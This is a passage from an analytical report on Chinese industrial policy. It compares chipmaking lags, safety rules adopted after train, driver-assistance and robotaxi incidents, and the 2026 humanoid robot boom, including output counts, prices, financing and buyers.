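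Progress in advanced chips was slower. For each generation of processor, the table compares the first phone to use a chip from TSMC or Samsung, the leading manufacturers, with the first to use one from SMIC.

| Generation | TSMC or Samsung | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 nm | 2015 | 2020 | 5 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |

The American restrictions on SMIC, which began in earnest in December 2020, can't be the main cause of the five-year lag in the first row. SMIC could buy the equipment for 14-nanometre chips but still took five years longer than its rivals to master the process. Wuhan Hongxin's failure is similar evidence about policy, since it had an ASML machine on site and a famous engineer in charge.

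Export controls matter more in the later rows. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns in a single pass. In October 2022 the United States also restricted sales of other advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Its 5-nanometre chips also fit fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC's. The steady lag in years therefore understates how far behind SMIC is on cost and volume.

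The controls also helped Chinese suppliers by bringing them orders. Huawei, the phone and network equipment maker, bought its best processors from TSMC until American rules cut it off in 2020. It then became SMIC's most important customer for advanced chips. Without the controls, SMIC would have had better machines but probably fewer orders, so the net effect on its technology is hard to estimate.

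US export controls did the clearest damage in memory chips. State money had helped YMTC catch up with the world's leaders in about six years, and by late 2022 it was selling flash chips with 232 layers of memory cells. That December the United States put YMTC on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from American equipment and made it much harder to expand.

### Scale-limited and know-how-limited sectors

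These cases suggest there are two kinds of sector. In a **scale-limited** sector, the technology is known, a newcomer can buy the equipment to make a decent product, and the main task is to produce more at lower cost. Bulk carriers, solar panels, simple robots and mature chips are examples. State support brings rapid growth in these sectors, and usually a glut.

A **know-how-limited** sector depends on skills that engineers build up over years, or on inputs that foreign firms or governments can withhold. High-precision robots and advanced chips are both in this category. Subsidies still help, but results take longer, and money can go to firms like Wuhan Hongxin that have no realistic chance of success.

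Skills gaps and restricted inputs call for different forecasts. Practice gradually closes a skills gap, as it did for Chinese battery makers, but a blocked input can hold a sector back until the ban ends or domestic firms develop a substitute, however much practice they get with everything else.

Humanoids depend on both manufacturing scale and specialized know-how. Motors, batteries and frames are limited mainly by scale, so they should get cheaper as output grows. Precise screws and dexterous hands take know-how, and most leading Chinese makers rely on Nvidia's chips and software, which the US government could restrict. Progress on software for reliable autonomous work is even harder to forecast, because Chinese firms have no finished foreign product to copy.

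## High-speed trains and driver assistance: safety rules after fatal crashes

Unreliable control systems do the most harm in machines that carry people. China put high-speed trains and automated driving features into wide use within a few years, and fatal crashes followed for both. The time the government took to respond gives a rough idea of how soon binding rules for humanoids might follow an accident.

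### A railway built in a hurry

China opened its first 350 km/h line, between Beijing and Tianjin, in August 2008. That November the government responded to the financial crisis with a 4 trillion yuan stimulus, much of it for railways. By the end of 2010 the high-speed network was the longest in the world, with more than 8,000 km of track, counting older lines upgraded for faster trains.

The Ministry of Railways planned the lines, bought the equipment, ran the trains and also supervised their safety. Liu Zhijun led it from 2003 until February 2011, when he lost his post over corruption. His successor, Sheng Guangzu, announced in April that top speeds would fall from 350 to 300 km/h in July, so the ministry had begun to slow its trains before the crash.

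On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning struck the Ningbo–Wenzhou line, which had opened less than two years earlier. A train stopped on a viaduct near Wenzhou, and another hit it from behind, sending four carriages off the edge. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172, according to Beijing Review (2011).

The official inquiry traced the collision to a signalling unit at Wenzhou South station. The unit records which stretches of track are occupied and sets the signals to match. A well-designed unit turns signals red when it stops receiving information. When a fuse blew in this one, it kept using its last reading, which showed empty track. As a result, a signal behind the stopped train stayed green. Railway Gazette reported that a technician noticed three faulty signals nearby but missed the green one.

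A subsidiary of the state-owned China Railway Signal and Communication Corporation had designed the unit. The inquiry found that the design had serious flaws and that the ministry had broken the rules when it tendered for the equipment, reviewed it and approved it for use. Engineers could probably have found the fault before the line opened by removing the fuse and checking whether the signal turned red.

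### How one ministry corrected itself

Officials ordered a safety check the day after the crash. On 10 August the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to cut train speeds to 300 km/h on lines designed for 350 and to 200 km/h on lines designed for 250, according to the timeline in China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011). The government also stopped approving new high-speed projects. The ministry halted construction, recalled the flawed equipment and modified the controls on three lines, China Daily reported.

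The ministry could do this quickly because it ran every train and owned nearly all the track. But the same concentration of power had let it approve its own purchases with no outsider able to object. The inquiry blamed 54 people, including Liu, and published its report on 28 December, more than a month after the legal deadline (Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011)).

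In March 2013 the government abolished the railway ministry. A state company took over the trains, and a new agency, the National Railway Administration, became the safety regulator. That August the State Council issued new railway safety regulations, which took effect in January 2014 and require firms to get the regulator's approval before making signalling control systems. The collision was only one reason for the new rules, since breaking up the ministry would have required changes anyway.

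The pause slowed construction only briefly. Investment in railway building fell by about a third in 2011, partly because banks had become more cautious about lending to the ministry. The network then grew to about 48,000 km by the end of 2024. Trains began running at 350 km/h again in 2017, on the Beijing–Shanghai line.

After the Wenzhou crash, the high-speed network had no comparable accident through the end of 2025. The best-known fatal accident in that period killed a driver in June 2022, when a train hit a mudslide in Guizhou province and derailed. This is a very good record for a system that carries around 3 billion passengers a year. It's hard to say how much the reforms contributed, because equipment and operating experience also improved.

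### Selling driver assistance

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Chinese regulators call this combined driver assistance. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions and alerts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within its operating area.

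Carmakers in the price war used Level 2 driver assistance to attract buyers. In February 2025 BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, began offering its "God's Eye" system at no extra charge on cars priced from 69,800 yuan. Carmakers across the industry advertised "smart driving" or even "autonomous driving", although the driver remained legally responsible. In the first seven months of 2025, about 63 percent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 driver assistance.

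The risks were known by August 2021, when an entrepreneur, Lin Wenqin, died in a NIO car on an expressway in Fujian province with navigation assistance switched on. NIO had released the feature, which follows a route and changes lanes by itself, less than a year before. The crash prompted a public argument about the marketing of such systems, but five years later China still had no binding standard in force for them.

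### The Xiaomi crash

A crash on an expressway in Anhui province on the night of 29 March 2025 changed policy. A Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with navigation assistance on when it reached roadworks that closed its lane. According to Xiaomi's published data, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. Between two and four seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire. Three university students died.

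Xiaomi's figures imply that the barrier was roughly 60 to 120 metres away when the warning sounded. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the braking rate. At 116 km/h, or 32.2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs

d = 32.2 × 1.5 + 32.2² / 16 ≈ 113 m

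The system relied on the driver as a backup, but even an alert driver would have had too little time to take over reliably. Any robot that depends on a remote operator to step in could have the same problem.

On 16 April the industry ministry, MIIT, called in about sixty car industry representatives. According to press accounts, it told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements, and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. It also required companies to test over-the-air updates, which change a car's software remotely, and report them to the authorities before sending them out. MIIT and the market regulator had already tightened the rules on updates in a notice a month before the crash, so the meeting mostly extended and enforced an existing policy.

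In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their driver assistance could fail to recognise or handle some extreme situations on motorways, and it fixed them with an over-the-air update. Remote updates are the quickest way to correct such a hazard, but they also let a firm send out poorly tested software overnight.

The crash did not hurt Xiaomi's sales for long. In June the company reported receiving 289,000 orders for its second car within an hour. Chinese buyers evidently punished the company less than regulators might have hoped, which makes binding rules more important.

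### A binding standard

MIIT started work on a mandatory standard for combined driver assistance in 2024 and published a draft for comment in September 2025. It published a near-final text in April 2026 (Internet Info Agency, *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released*, 2026). The government approved the standard, GB 47955-2026, on 27 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

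Under the standard, engineers test cars on a track and on public roads, and assessors review the manufacturer's documents (Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026)). The standard sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, systems that can change lanes, and navigation assistance. Drivers must read the instructions and complete training before they use a system. They must also keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and the car must warn them when they do not, according to the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026).

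By the time the government issued the standard, 70 percent of new passenger cars had combined driver assistance and more than 30 percent had the navigation version, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). An article on People's Daily Online (2026) attributed the rule to uneven product quality, unclear system limits and frequent accidents from misuse. MIIT's announcement, reprinted by Beijing News (2026), gives no compliance date for models already on sale.

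Regulators have also begun to check what companies do in practice. In August 2026 four agencies launched a year-long inspection campaign that covers whether carmakers have tested their driver assistance properly and whether their advertisements match what it can do. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a legal tracker compiled with language models and, by its own account, not authoritative, lists the campaign among dozens of recent measures. In September the Supreme People's Court told judges they may order carmakers to hand over driving data after a crash.

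### Conditional permits and the Wuhan outage

China has introduced Level 3 cars more cautiously. MIIT approved the first two models, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, in December 2025. Changan's could drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and Arcfox's at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Designated companies operated the cars on approved stretches of road, and private buyers could not use the feature. A draft revision of the road traffic law would make the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations while the system is driving, but the legislature had not passed it by late November 2026.

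Robotaxis spread faster. In August 2022, Baidu's Apollo Go service began carrying paying passengers in Wuhan with no one in the driver's seat. By mid-2026 it covered 28 cities worldwide and its cars had driven more than 240 million km without a driver, according to company figures quoted by the news site FintecDaily (2026).

Some accidents had already happened. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger drove into a construction pit in Chongqing, and that December a robotaxi from another company, Hello, injured two pedestrians in Zhuzhou.

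In the largest incident, about 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, some of them in fast-moving traffic (Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026)). Police reported no injuries. A commentary on the news portal Ifeng (2026) says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as programmed for emergencies. It adds that several other vehicles ran into the back of stopped cars and that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. Among passengers who described using the emergency button, one reached an operator within seconds and another was cut off repeatedly. By early September Baidu had not explained the cause of the failure.

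When the signalling unit at Wenzhou failed, it showed a green light instead of red. The Wuhan cars stopped when they failed, but stopping in a traffic lane is not safe either. Cutting the power to a humanoid is also unsafe, because a robot balancing on two legs will fall.

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. On 29 April Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that MIIT and other agencies had stopped issuing new Level 4 permits and told local governments to strengthen safety reviews. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets or enter new cities. Unlike the speed cuts after Wenzhou, the freeze stopped expansion but let Baidu's rivals keep running the cars they had.

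The freeze was brief, and China was issuing robotaxi permits again by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in early August. Pony.ai and Toyota began a new pilot in Guangzhou on 16 November (Gasgoo, *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou*, 2026). Robotaxis brought in about 40 percent of Pony.ai's third-quarter revenue, the business site TMTPost (2026) reported.

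Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in November that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers (Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026)). A comparison based on crashes would miss much of what went wrong in Wuhan, where the main harm was blocked roads and stranded passengers. A software fault can also stop a hundred cars at once, while human drivers make mistakes separately.

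New local rules address some of these failures. Since 30 October, Shanghai has required companies to send staff to a stranded driverless test car within 15 minutes. By default, each one needs its own remote safety officer, though the city can allow one officer to supervise up to three cars.

The government issued a broader national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, replacing a recommended standard from 2024 (TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026)). It requires systems to drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human. The near-final draft also required a car to handle a lost connection without relying on remote help.

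### How long the corrections took

The table measures each delay from the event that prompted the government to act. The robotaxi column uses the date Bloomberg reported the permit freeze, which may have started earlier.

| | High-speed rail (Wenzhou) | Driver assistance (Xiaomi SU7) | Robotaxis (Wuhan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment to accident | 22 months | 12 months | 44 months |
| Accident to interim order | 18 days | 18 days | at most 29 days |
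| Interim order to binding rule issued | 24 months | 14 months | 3 months |
| Interim order to binding rule in force | 29 months | 21 months | 14 months |

All three orders came within a month, though the identical 18 days are a coincidence. Binding rules took effect one to two and a half years later. Until then, passengers depended on the interim orders, which worked much better on the railway than on the roads. The State Council could slow every train in the country, whereas MIIT had to rely on dozens of competing carmakers to change their advertising and software. The share of new cars with driver assistance also kept rising.

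The length of the delay depends heavily on where the count starts. The driver assistance standard will have taken more than five years to come into force if the count starts at the 2021 NIO crash. The first row is the least reliable because it depends on whether one counts from the launch of the technology, a particular line or a particular car.

Officials had begun work on both driving standards before the crashes, so the delays don't measure how long drafting takes after an accident. A crash may have sped up that work or just happened during it. A mandatory standard for humanoids could take longer to arrive after an accident if no one has started work on it by then.

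Two fatal cases also cannot show how often fast deployment leads to deaths. They are well known because people died, and both drew enormous public anger, which probably made the government act faster. It might not issue an order after a series of minor injuries in factories.

### Where the tests came first

Chinese aviation shows that state support does not always put deployment ahead of testing. The C919, a state-backed airliner, first flew in May 2017. China's aviation regulator certified it in September 2022, and it carried its first commercial passengers in May 2023. The regulator also required EHang, a Guangzhou company, to get its pilotless two-seat aircraft certified before selling rides. The regulator published special safety conditions for the aircraft in 2022, certified the design in October 2023 and licensed the first commercial operators in March 2025.

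EHang's aircraft is the closer parallel to humanoids because it was a new kind of autonomous machine with no established standard. But the regulator could already keep any aircraft from flying until it passed the kind of tests that aviation authorities everywhere expect.

The Level 3 standard is a partial exception to the pattern of safety rules following fatal crashes. MIIT limited the first cars to a few roads and issued a binding standard before private buyers could use the feature widely. The same standard came late for robotaxis, which had already run without drivers in Wuhan for four years. Companies needed a permit before they could operate in aviation or Level 3 driving, but robot makers can still sell industrial robots without the CR safety mark.

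## Humanoid robots: state support, output and buyers by the end of 2026

Chinese humanoid makers do not need the kind of permit that aviation firms need, and they have expanded very quickly. In the first half of 2026 they made more than 40,000 robots, over three times as many as in all of 2025. Buyers have been slower to find work for the robots.

### Support from the centre and the cities

In the March 2025 government work report, the annual statement of official priorities, Premier Li Qiang named embodied AI among the industries China should develop. The largest sum available comes from the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund and three regional funds, which MERICS reports will invest 1 trillion yuan (about 120 billion euros) over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year, which robot makers must share with other emerging technologies.

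Some provinces and cities also pay up to 30 percent of the cost of projects that develop automation technology, and some offer discounts on humanoids. In the shipbuilding model, support that grew with a yard's output wasted less money than support for opening a yard. So the discounts are probably better value than the project funding, provided the buyers have a use for the robots.

Large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups. Language models can learn from existing text, but robots need matching records of images, instructions, touch and position, which are scarce. Teleoperation is one way to collect them. Makers can't easily share the data because their robots differ in hardware and software.

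In June 2026, MIIT and the agency that supervises state-owned firms launched a drive to deploy humanoid robots. They wanted robots in regular use in some workplaces by the end of the year, more than 100 high-value uses, and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 units (Caixin, 2026). *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes the last goal as more than 10,000 robots in commercial use.

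Officials could declare the capacity goal met once makers had enough factories, staff and orders, whether or not any robots were in use. China's wind power quota had the same weakness, because turbines counted toward it before they were connected to the grid.

The drive also encourages makers to lease robots or charge by results, according to the newspaper Economic Information Daily (2026). Such contracts are a better safeguard than a sales subsidy because the maker bears more of the cost of a robot that doesn't work. By October companies were testing or using robots in more than 300 priority settings, including warehouses, restaurants and shops, according to *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026).

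### Many makers, five large sellers

In November 2025 Li Chao, spokesperson for the NDRC, China's planning agency, said that more than 150 Chinese companies were building humanoids and that the number was rising. McNamee's *China warns of bubble risk in humanoid robot sector* reports that Li also warned that a flood of "highly similar" products could leave less room for research. The agency promised better rules for companies entering and leaving the industry.

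Chinese makers had more than 330 humanoid robot models in 2025, Economic Information Daily reported. By July 2026 they had more than 400, over half of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Five Chinese companies shipped 86 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures quoted in *China's Humanoid Robot Boom, Part III* (Lucia, 2026). The largest, AgiBot, shipped 9,700 robots, or 43.1 percent of the world total (Counterpoint data in Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

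These figures put the world total at about 22,500, which leaves some 3,150 robots for all other makers. Even if foreign firms shipped none of those, the other 145 or so Chinese makers would have averaged only about 20 each. China's industrial robot firms averaged up to 90 robots each in 2016, when officials were already warning of overcapacity.

Many of the newcomers make parts rather than whole robots. Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) describes Avonflow, a maker of heated towel rails that will supply load-bearing parts to a North American humanoid company, and Dechang, which started with vacuum-cleaner motors and now makes motors for robot hands. Robot parts often make up less than 1 percent of such firms' sales. Leili, which began with motors for home appliances, earned 17.84 million yuan from robot parts in the first half of 2026, or 0.77 percent of its revenue. These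 suppliers could survive a slump in humanoids, so a shakeout would mostly hurt specialist robot makers.

Some component figures also overstate the humanoid boom. RoboSense shipped 185,500 lidar units (laser scanners) for robots in the first quarter of 2026, but it expects to sell more than 600,000 that year for lawn mowers alone.

In late November, the business newspaper Yicai (2026) reported that nearly 30 robotics companies had failed in two years.

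### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how many humanoids China makes and sells differ by a factor of two. The figures below come from MERICS, MIIT, the press and the Chinese research firm GGII. GGII's numbers are from China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026).

| Period | What the figure covers | Robots | Source |
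|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Made in China | 12,800 | MERICS |
| 2025 | Chinese shipments | 14,400 | GGII |
| 2025 | Shipped by Chinese makers | about 17,000 | Economic Information Daily |
| First half of 2026 | Made in China | over 40,000 | MIIT |
| First half of 2026 | Shipped worldwide | about 19,100 | Global Times |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | Made in China | over 100,000 | MIIT |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | Chinese shipments | just over 50,000 | GGII |

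On these figures, Chinese firms shipped more robots in 2025 than they made. Sales from old stock can't explain that, because the whole world shipped only about 2,600 humanoids in 2024, according to the financial site CFi (2026). The figures must cover different sets of robots. Some may include child-sized robots or robots on wheeled bases that others leave out. Differences in definition alone can therefore change a total by about a third.

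In the first half of 2026, Chinese factories made at least 40,000 robots, while makers worldwide shipped 19,100, or 22,500 if estimated from AgiBot's market share. Unsold stock may explain part of the gap. Makers also keep robots for their own testing and data collection, and shipment trackers may leave out the cheapest small models. Unsold stock would suggest a glut, whereas robots kept for training are closer to an investment.

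The forecasts for the whole year have the same problem. Gan Xiaobin, an official at MIIT, first forecast output of more than 100,000 on 7 July, according to Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026), and a colleague repeated the figure in October. GGII lowered its shipment forecast from over 60,000 to just over 50,000. It expects almost 60,000 shipments worldwide, so exports cannot explain the difference. If the ministry and GGII are both right, Chinese factories will make at least 40,000 robots this year that are not included in GGII's worldwide shipment forecast.

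GGII's lower figure would still be about three and a half times its total for 2025. Zheng Liyang, the firm's general manager, blamed the shortfall on slow deployment. Factories had not yet found ways to use the robots profitably, and dexterous hands needed more development before wide use.

MIIT's draft plan for humanoid standards could make the robots easier to count. It proposes a unique identifier for each robot, much like a vehicle registration number. It also defines humanoids as machines that can "autonomously perform complex tasks", which would exclude many of the robots now on sale.

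### What a humanoid costs

According to GGII figures reported by Yicai Global, the average price in 2026 is about 20,000 yuan for a humanoid shorter than 1.2 metres, 115,000 yuan for one between 1.2 and 1.6 metres, and 268,000 yuan for a taller one. The cheapest models cost much less. Noetix sells its Bumi for 9,998 yuan, and Unitree's R1 starts at 26,900 yuan. Astribot's T1, which is meant for industry, starts at 89,900 yuan.

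An adult-size robot costs two thirds more than Guotai's break-even price of 160,000 yuan, and more than three times the 80,000 yuan worth paying for a robot that works at half a worker's speed. Smaller robots are cheap enough, but few factories have jobs that suit them.

Unitree's average humanoid price fell from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. It fell partly because the mix of models changed. The company sold only about five humanoids in 2023, all large H1s, and its later sales included the smaller G1. The price of the basic G1 fell 14 percent, from 99,000 yuan to 85,000, according to the technology outlet Chaping (2026).

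Parts have become cheaper too. Some dexterous hands cost hundreds of thousands of yuan a few years ago, and factories now make some models in volume for around 10,000. Global Times reports that a joint motor now costs 500 to 600 yuan, compared with 50,000 to 60,000 in 2018. That 99 percent drop probably reflects different grades of motor as well as progress.

Unitree's costs fell faster than its prices between 2023 and 2025, which raised its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, from 44 to 60 percent. The quarterly margin then fell from 58.4 to 50.6 percent over the first three quarters of 2026, according to Z Finance (2026), a business column on the portal Ifeng. A price war could explain the drop, but so could a shift towards cheaper models like the R1.

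### More money from investors than from customers

Chinese humanoid makers raised 81.8 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, and makers of components such as robot hands raised another 14.8 billion, according to GGII. Together they raised almost ten times the roughly 10 billion yuan that GGII expects in Chinese humanoid sales for the whole year.

Some of this money is public, because at least four of the five leading makers have state-linked funds among their backers (*China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026)). Large companies and the stock market supply much of the rest. The robotics arm of the carmaker XPeng raised more than $900 million in August. Unitree went public in Shanghai the same month at 150.80 yuan a share, and the price peaked at 1,100 yuan before falling to 666 by late October (Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*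 (2026)). On 28 October the company was worth 281 billion yuan, about 166 times its 2025 revenue.

Financing cooled in the fourth quarter. That could matter more than a fall in sales, because most makers lose money and depend on new investment. The table gives the 2025 results of five companies, in millions of yuan, collected by Shudushe (2026), a Chinese data-journalism outlet.

| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss |
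|---|---|---|
| UBTech | 2,001 | −790 |
| Unitree | 1,699 | +278 |
| Dobot | 492 | −84 |
| Deep Robotics | 337 | +29 |
| Leju | 258 | −71 |

Humanoid makers' revenue includes other products. Humanoids made up 52 percent of Unitree's sales, much of UBTech's revenue came from other kinds of robot, and Dobot started out making robotic arms. The two profitable companies both have a strong business in four-legged robots.

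Unitree's lead is getting more expensive to keep. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 70 percent to 665 million yuan, but its net profit fell 17 percent. Research spending was three and a half times as high as a year earlier and equal to 19 percent of revenue. Most of it went to AI models, computing power, staff and new products. Over the first nine months, the increase in research and sales spending exceeded the increase in gross profit.

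### Who buys them

Unitree's filings are the clearest evidence of demand. According to its prospectus, about three quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 came from research and education, and most of the rest from commercial and consumer uses. Industrial uses brought in 9 percent. A Sina finance column (2026) pointed out that revenue from clearly industrial settings was only 15.7 million yuan. That would buy 94 robots at the average price in those months.

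Wang Xingxing told investors before the listing that nearly 10 percent of the humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025 had gone to industrial settings (the Sina channel 新机发布台, in *宇树科技王兴兴谈AI机器人取代人工* (2026)). That would be about 550 of some 5,500 robots. Wang was promoting the shares and may have used a broad definition. The wider industrial category in the prospectus gives a similar share, also no more than 10 percent. In October 2026 Caixin still described shows and research as the main uses.

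Shows and rentals have been a good business. At the 3,000 yuan a day that the Hangzhou livestreamer Ai Lin charges, a G1 would earn back its 85,000-yuan price in 29 days of hire. Such returns attract more owners, who then compete for the same weddings and exhibitions. In its listing announcement, Unitree (2026) warned investors that falling rental demand could lead manufacturers to compete on price. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 but grew only 49 percent in the first half of 2026, and the company attributed the slowdown partly to cooling enthusiasm and tougher competition (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026).

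UBTech sells larger, more expensive robots and has concentrated on factories, but some of its biggest orders have come from data-collection projects. In late 2025 it announced a 159-million-yuan order for a centre in Zigong, in Sichuan province, and a 264-million-yuan order for one in Fangchenggang, on the border with Vietnam. The two make up about a third of the 1.3 billion yuan in orders it reported that year for Walker, its main humanoid line. Robots in these centres produce training data, so the orders depend more on public and investor confidence in future robots than on what today's robots can do.

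The share of demand that the state pays for is hard to estimate. Most Chinese universities are public, local governments help fund training centres, and state-owned firms have to take part in the June drive. If that drive put 10,000 robots to work this year, that would be a fifth of GGII's shipment forecast. Adding laboratories and training centres could plausibly bring the publicly funded share to half or more. But Unitree also sells to researchers and hobbyists abroad, and private companies pay for many of the rental and show robots.

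Part of the remaining demand comes from inside the industry. Longcheer, a contract manufacturer of smartphones, hosts AgiBot's robots in its Nanchang tablet factory and also sells equipment for collecting robot training data. Such customers have a reason to buy even if the robots don't save them labour. A better test, suggested to Lucia by Jiang Han of the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, is whether customers place repeat orders and how soon a robot pays for itself. Large repeat orders were still rare in September 2026.

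### What the robots do at work

In the spring of 2026, AgiBot broadcast its robots live as they worked an eight-hour shift at the Nanchang factory. It planned to have 100 of them at work in the third quarter, before moving into car, chip and energy plants. Those 100 robots equal about 1 percent of the number it shipped in the first half of the year.

Other factory jobs are similarly narrow. UBTech's Walker robots inspect parts, sort materials and do simple assembly in electric-car plants. Kepler's K2 carries loads of up to 30 kilograms. The appliance maker Midea uses a six-armed robot at its washing machine plant in Wuxi, which suggests that manufacturers free to choose may not choose a human shape.

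At a robotics conference in Beijing on 20 August, the day after Unitree's listing, Wang said that a well-trained robot can succeed nearly 100 percent of the time in a fixed setting, but that the rate drops sharply if the objects or surroundings change (Chen and Lü, China News Service, 2026). He also said that robots were still less efficient than people, which was the main reason the company had not promoted them widely for factories and homes (Eastmoney, 2026). Unitree's shares opened about 15 percent lower that day, according to Caixin.

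A robot with a high success rate can still depend on people. Suppose a worker places a part every six seconds, or 4,800 in an eight-hour shift, and a robot works at half that speed. If the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time, it fails 24 times a shift, or once every 20 minutes. One person could look after several such robots, but they could not run unattended.

Most humanoids follow pre-programmed routines or have an operator controlling them, according to *China tech war expands to humanoid robots*. The products on sale help explain why. Unitree's robots come with software that controls their movement, and some, including the G1, also have a language model. But the company told investors that it had not yet put its general model for physical tasks into its products at scale and was still testing it in its own factory and other pilot sites. Buyers get a machine that can balance, walk and,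 in some cases, talk, but they have to program or train it to do a job. Researchers are happy to do that, but most factories want a robot that is ready to work.

### Strong hardware, borrowed software

Chinese robot makers have a large advantage in parts. MERICS reports that 63 percent of the key companies in the world's supply chain for humanoid components are Chinese. Carmakers reuse their own technology. XPeng, for example, fits its Iron robot with sensors and navigation software from its driver assistance work. Unitree makes more than 90 percent of its core components, including motors, gears and lidar, and can sell robots for less than half what foreign rivals charge.

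The main hardware gap is in precision. Chinese firms still depend on German and Japanese suppliers for the best ball screws, though local makers of other robot screws are cutting their prices. Cheap Chinese robot hands have not solved the dexterity problem either. According to Yicai, Wang told an internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that robots were still poor at jobs such as taking a phone apart or threading a needle because AI models do not handle contact and touch well enough, a problem he calls "the last few millimetres".

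Better hands would therefore help only if the software also improved, and the two sides of the industry disagree about how to do that. MIIT lists a shortage of real-world robot data among the industry's weaknesses, and the training centres are meant to supply that data. Wang argues that robot firms already waste much of their data and that the hard part is training models that use it well. That view suits Unitree, which had done little large-scale data collection before its listing. But if Wang is right, many of the robots that cities are buying for training centres will produce recordings of limited value.

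Most leading Chinese makers depend on Nvidia for software and chips. They train robots in its simulators and run them on its Jetson computers. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest Jetson. Chinese chipmakers are developing alternatives.

A similar dependence may be forming around the AI models. Wang said in late November that general-purpose models could now handle most of the reasoning and planning a robot needs, and that Unitree was pursuing partnerships with foreign companies that make such models.

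## What the record predicts about the pace of deployment

China's earlier campaigns followed a fairly regular timetable for building factories and cutting prices. The speed at which buyers put the products to use varied much more, and for humanoids it is harder to forecast than factory construction or prices.

### Three or four years to a glut

In the table, each campaign runs from the start of national support (or, for solar panels, the first city subsidies) to the first clear oversupply. A dash marks a figure that is missing or not comparable.

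| Sector | Support began | Glut | Years | Fall in price | Number of firms | Source of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Bulk carriers 17% cheaper than without subsidies | Active yards down by almost half, 2009–2020 | Shipping firms during a trade boom |
| Solar panels | 2007 | 2011 | 4 | 91%, 2004–2019 | Hundreds of polysilicon makers, most now bankrupt | European, then Chinese, subsidies for solar power |
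| Wind turbines | 2007 | 2010 | 3 | – | – | Power companies meeting a state quota |
| Industrial robots | 2013 | 2016 | 3 | – | Over 800 in 2016 | Factories, some with city subsidies |
| Electric cars | 2009 | 2023 | 14 | Batteries over 90% in about a decade | About 500 registered in 2019, 200 producing in 2024 | Car buyers with rebates and tax relief |
| Advanced chips | 2014 | None | – | – | A wave of failed projects by 2020 | Chinese phone makers |
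| Humanoid robots | 2025 | – | – | 13% for large models, 2026–2027 (forecast) | Over 150 in 2025 | Researchers, shows, state-backed buyers |

In four of the six earlier sectors, firms rushed in and built too much capacity within four years. They then cut prices and closed slowly, and their factories often remained after the firms were gone. Overcapacity in electric cars took much longer to develop, probably because few people could afford one until batteries got cheaper, so firms had less reason to build factories for millions of cars. Advanced chips had no glut because Chinese firms struggled to make them.

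Humanoids look more like the quick cases. Embodied AI became a national priority in March 2025, but MIIT had already raised the importance of humanoids by January 2024, according to the Goldman Sachs report *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024). Counting three or four years from those dates puts a glut between early 2027 and early 2029.

The last column matters more for deployment. Solar panels and electric cars already worked and had subsidised buyers, so every price cut brought in more customers, but a factory has little use for a cheap robot that can't do the job.

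### What would make a humanoid pay

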